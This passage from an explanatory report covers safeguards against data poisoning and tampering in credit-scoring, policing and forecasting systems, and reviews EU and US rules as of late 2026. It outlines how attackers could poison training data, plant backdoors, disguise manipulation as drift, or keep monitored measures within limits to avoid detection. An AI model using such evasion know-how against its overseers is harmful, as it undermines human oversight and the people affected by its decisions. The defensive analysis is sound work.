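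Complaints are most useful for finding wrongful refusals, which leave no repayment record. They are much less useful for wrongful approvals, because a borrower who got a loan with a false payslip has no reason to complain. An adversary could also invent complaints, as the trolls who reported TikTok videos did, so the bank would have to check a sample of them before changing the model.

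## What other safeguards are available, and what do the rules require?

An organisation can make it harder to feed false data into its system, and it can test the system on cases where the correct answer is already known. Each safeguard stops only some manipulations.

### Signed and traceable data

Official advice concentrates on protecting data from tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a *hash* of each dataset. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing one digit of the file changes the code. The guide also recommends digital signatures, which show who approved each version, and an append-only ledger, in which staff can add corrections but cannot erase earlier entries.

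Such a ledger would expose the insider who relabelled 50 people as rearrested, because it would keep the original labels and record who made each change. It would not expose the crooked broker, because the payslips were false before they reached the bank, which would sign and store them just like genuine ones. A signature from the employer would help, but few banks could make every employer provide one. A hash might not have exposed fast16 either, because the malware changed programs as the computer read them and left the copies on disk unchanged.

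Traceable data also helps a bank repair the damage. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the source and a hash of each passage that a language model retrieves. If the report about the hospital group's closure proved false, the bank could use these records to find and reconsider every applicant the report had affected. The records would also show whether a document kept turning up in unrelated cases.

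These controls require extra computing and storage, and sometimes slow the system down. Schneier on Security adds that they are particularly hard to build into old systems.

### Limits on a single source

The rival lender's accomplices needed only 16 defaults to raise nurses' recorded default rate from 4% to 5.5% and stop the bank lending to them. The bank could have limited how much any one source contributes to the training data. If a source supplies a share s of a group's records, then

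new rate = (1 − s) × old rate + s × the source's own rate

With s capped at 1%, a source whose borrowers all default can raise the rate from 4% to at most 4.96%, just under the bank's limit of 5%.

Deciding what counts as one source is hard. If the accomplices apply through two brokers, with eight loans each, neither broker reaches the cap and all 16 defaults count. The bank could also group applications by address or device, but honest applicants share those too. A cap also discards good data. If an honest broker brings in a fifth of all nurses, the cap would exclude most of those records.

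For text from the web, the NSA guide suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. A trading agent could similarly wait for a second report before acting on news, but it would then trade later than its competitors. It could also still mistake two copies of one false story for independent reports.

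### Training that tolerates false records

Before training, a bank can remove records that look unusual. This catches crude forgeries but would probably miss the 50 relabelled people, whose records looked like any others from their district. The NSA guide also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are only a few. That should work better against a bias about nurses than against a backdoor, since extra clean data made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

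A *certified bound* is a mathematical guarantee that a certain number of false records cannot change a decision. One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the training data. Suppose the bank uses a fixed rule to split 53,000 loan records into 101 parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote on every application. A false record ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 models vote to approve an applicant and 31 to refuse, adding 19 false records could narrow the result to 51 against 50 but could not reverse it.

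The guarantee offers little protection in close decisions. An applicant near the 5% limit might split the models 52 to 49, and two false records could then reverse the result. A small systematic error matters most for these applicants. Each model also learns from only about 525 loans, around 16 of them defaults, so the vote would probably be less accurate than one model trained on all the loans. The guarantee does not cover false payslips in new applications or a computer that has been tampered with.

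### Test cases with known answers

A bank can keep a fixed set of old applications with the scores they should receive and run them through the live system every day, which costs almost nothing. If somebody makes the system understate every risk by half a point, every test score rises by 5 points. One test case is enough to show this, because the same application should get the same score each time.

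An exact comparison works only until the next model update, because retraining changes scores for legitimate reasons. The bank then has to compare the new scores with what earlier borrowers actually did, and chance can again affect the result. Shen and colleagues recommend using several independent datasets with enough hard cases, and reporting results separately by difficulty. The bank's hard cases are those near the 5% limit.

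Fixed tests miss any manipulation that their cases do not trigger. A backdoor goes undetected if no case contains its trigger, and fast16 would have passed any test in which the simulated density stayed below 30. An adversary who knows the test cases can also make the system handle them correctly, so the bank should mix test cases with live applications.

### Recalculation on a separate system

The bank can also recalculate live decisions by running the same model on a computer from another supplier, outside its main network, and investigate any difference too large to be caused by rounding. The separation is essential because a second computer on a network infected with fast16 would probably have given the same wrong answer.

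The bank does not have to recalculate everything. If tampering affects a share q of applications, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For tampering that affects one application in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 recalculations for a 95% chance of including one.

If the backdoor is in the model, both computers will reproduce it, so the bank would need a separately built model for comparison. Either way, the bank has to pay for a second system and keep it secure.

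### Approving and reversing changes

The 16 false defaults harmed no nurses until the bank retrained its model. Before a new version goes live, a second person could compare it with the old one on the same recent applications. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants are nurses, and the new model refuses all of them. The overall approval rate falls by at most two percentage points, but a breakdown by occupation shows the refusals. The reviewer can then look at the defaults behind the change. A patient adversary could make each version differ only slightly from the last, so the reviewer should also compare the new version with a much older one.

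If a new version turns out to be corrupt, the bank can go back to an earlier one, provided it has kept that model and its data. The earlier version must predate the manipulation. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came 19 months after the manipulation began, so every version from those months would be suspect. Going back also discards what the model has since learned from honest customers, and it does not recover money already lent. Even when nothing is wrong, the approval step delays the bank's response to real changes.

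### Random checks

Most of these safeguards work best if the defender guesses correctly where an adversary will act. A random check doesn't depend on that guess, and it can also produce outcomes the organisation would otherwise never see.

Suppose a lender rejects 100,000 applicants a year and approves a random 1% of them anyway. A year after each loan, it learns whether the borrower repaid, so each year's experiment yields 1,000 outcomes. As before, the lender earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,500 on a default. At a default rate of p, the average result per loan is

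$500 − $10,000 × p

The table shows what the experiment would cost and how precisely it would measure the default rate among all rejected applicants.

| True default rate among rejected applicants | Defaults in 1,000 loans | Result for the lender | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | $100,000 gain | ±1.2 |
| 8% | 80 | $300,000 loss | ±1.7 |
| 12% | 120 | $700,000 loss | ±2.0 |
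| 20% | 200 | $1.5 million loss | ±2.5 |

If the lender approves 60% of applicants, as in the earlier example, it makes 150,000 loans a year and earns about $30 million on them at a default rate of 3%. A loss of $700,000 would be about 2% of those earnings.

The experiment can reveal large errors. If the model puts the average risk of rejected applicants at 12%, the lender has an 80% chance of noticing that the true figure is 9.2% or lower. But to notice that the true figure is 11.5%, the lender would need about 33,000 outcomes, which the experiment would take 33 years to produce.

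Errors in the model's estimates are even harder to detect for small groups. If 2,000 of the rejected applicants are nurses, about 20 of them get a loan. The lender should expect 0.8 defaults among these 20 if their true default rate is 4%, and 1.1 if the model's estimate of 5.5% is right, a difference too small to detect. But if the model had estimated nurses' risk at 30%, the lender would expect six defaults, and one or none would be strong evidence of an error.

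The lender can improve on this by approving more applicants in groups whose rejections have suddenly increased, or whose estimated risk is just above the limit. To distinguish a default rate of 4% from one of 5.5%, it would need to approve about 1,700 nurses, most of those it rejected. But loans near the limit are cheap to test. If the model is right, each loses $50 on average, or $85,000 in total, and if nurses really default at 4%, each earns $100. When the lender combines groups that it sampled at different rates, it has to weight the results. A borrower chosen from 100 rejected applicants represents all 100, so that result should count 50 times as much as one from a borrower chosen from two.

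These outcomes can also go into the training data, which can help correct the model's mistaken refusals of nurses. That makes the random draw worth attacking. If an insider gives 50 of the 1,000 places to accomplices who all default, the measured default rate rises from 12% to 16.4%. Somebody outside the lending team should run the draw and keep a signed record of it. Outsiders may also try to exploit the draw, since 100 forged applications would yield one loan on average. The lender can check identities before the draw and allow one application per person.

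These loans can also harm borrowers. Of 1,000 people who receive them, 120 may default and damage their credit records. The lender could exclude applicants with a very high estimated risk, and rules on affordable lending may require it to, but it will then not learn whether those estimates are right.

To catch the crooked broker, the bank can choose approved loans at random and telephone the borrowers' employers. Random approvals do not expose the broker, because the broker's clients get loans anyway. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 borrowers had false payslips, the formula for recalculations shows that 29 random calls give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the bank does not have to wait for anybody to default. The calls also let the bank distinguish the broker's fraud from the effects of the recession. If only one borrower in 1,000 has a false payslip, the bank needs about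 3,000 calls for the same chance.

A police force can reserve some patrols for areas chosen at random, whatever its software recommends. In the example with five false records, the software sends 60% of patrols to area A, as if A had one and a half times as much crime as B. Suppose that difference would give a random patrol a 12% chance of finding a crime in A and an 8% chance in B. The force would need about 880 random patrols in each area to distinguish this from equal crime, which would take nearly two and a half years at one patrol a day in each. Random patrols also keep some officers in an area that the software would otherwise abandon. They do not correct for what officers choose to look for, or for an officer who falsely reports finding a crime.

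In a warehouse, staff can count randomly chosen shelves each week, so a thief who alters the stock records cannot know which shelves to avoid. A count does not reveal a biased forecast. To find one, the firm could order 10% more than the forecast for a random selection of products. In the earlier example, customers wanted 1,000 units but the forecast had fallen to 941. If the firm ordered 1,035, the warehouse would sell all 1,000, which would show that the forecast was too low, and have 35 units left over for a week.

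### The rules in late 2026

Few of the existing rules both bind organisations and deal with deliberate manipulation.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (robustness) | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Attacks and ordinary faults |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 (oversight and monitoring) | In practice, from the same date | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Mainly ordinary faults and misuse |
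| EU AI Act, Article 5 (ban on some crime prediction) | Since February 2025 | Suppliers and users, including police | Unfair profiling, not manipulation |
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Ordinary errors and decline |
| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | No | Examiners of national banks | Attacks and ordinary faults |
| Allied guide to AI data security, May 2025 | No | Organisations that use AI | Poisoning and drift |

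Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The bank's refusal of nurses is a feedback loop of this kind, although a lender could argue that a model it retrains once a year does not "continue to learn".

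These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk list includes software used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, so it would cover the example bank. But it expressly excludes software used to detect financial fraud and does not mention share trading or stock forecasts.

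Article 15 also makes the provider, usually the company that developed the system, responsible for protecting it. In the Snoogle example, that is the company that planted the backdoor. Under Article 26, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the system. It must also monitor how the system works, although it can meet this duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. Article 14 requires a design that lets the overseers override the system and stay aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data for as long as the system is in use. Articles 14, 26 and 72 do not specifically require anyone to search for an adversary.

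In policing, the Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other software that assesses an individual's risk of offending counts as high-risk. Programs like PredPol, which forecast only where crime will happen, appear to fall outside both categories. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data with providers for monitoring, so a provider might never see the records that would reveal a manipulation. The Act does not bind British forces such as West Midlands Police.

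Canada has a directive on automated decisions by its federal government. Shen and colleagues quote its requirements for traceable data and scheduled checks to catch "unintentional outcomes". That wording does not suggest that the checks also look for deliberate ones.

### US banking guidance

US banks followed guidance from 2011 on the risk of relying on faulty models until the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, have independent experts challenge the model, and check whether it still works after changes in products, clients, data or markets. It does not list the actions of an adversary among those changes. The guidance is not enforceable, but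 regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance does not count simple arithmetic or software that only follows fixed rules as a model. It might therefore not cover the formula that turns the bank's risk estimate into a score, although an insider could bias every decision by changing the formula. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that this leaves banks to work out many of the risks themselves.

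The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It uses "super intelligence", the US government's new preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework covers poisoned data and models, and procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports a warning that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or third parties change it.

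The framework creates no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that departing from it is not by itself grounds for formal criticism, but that existing laws on lending and payments still apply. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework is meant mainly for generative AI and agents, so the advice that names poisoning is aimed mostly at newer systems. Other models, such as conventional credit-scoring models, fall under the April guidance, which was written with ordinary decline in performance in mind.

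### Advice that treats poisoning and drift together

The NSA guide calls the distinction between poisoning and drift crucial. It advises that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This may be true in most cases, since the guide says that attackers often want quick results. But a patient attacker could pass for drift. The gang that increased its payments by 5% a month would look harmless by this standard. A firm that follows the guide should still investigate a random sample of gradual changes.

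Other parts of the guide are more useful against a patient adversary. They recommend revalidating a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and protecting that data as carefully as the original training data. A bank that did this would examine the accomplices' defaults before they could affect nurses.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Some firms will find these safeguards too expensive, and Schneier on Security observes that companies often put speed to market ahead of integrity controls. The Federal Reserve guidance limits the expense by letting banks match their effort to a model's importance, so they may do little more than monitor a model they consider immaterial. That makes sense for accidental errors, but an adversary can deliberately target the model that gets the least attention. A bank should therefore include minor models in its random checks, even if it checks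 them rarely.

Suppliers may refuse to show a bank their code or training data. The Federal Reserve guidance accepts this but still expects the bank to monitor results. Privacy rules may also restrict an auditor's access to individual records. Firms have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their checks secret, because an adversary who knows which measures a firm monitors can keep those measures within their limits, as Shen and colleagues warn. Disclosure weakens random checks less. A lender can announce that it telephones the employers of 1% of its borrowers, and a broker still cannot tell which borrowers those are.

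Rules can also encourage organisations to produce documents instead of looking for errors. In June 2026, US examiners were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" for their AI systems, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. A bank could answer yes without having tested one. An examiner would learn more by adding 20 false records to a copy of the bank's training data and seeing how many the bank's staff found.

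That would help only if the examiner could act on a poor result. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the regulators to reverse recent policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. She argues that the changes leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.
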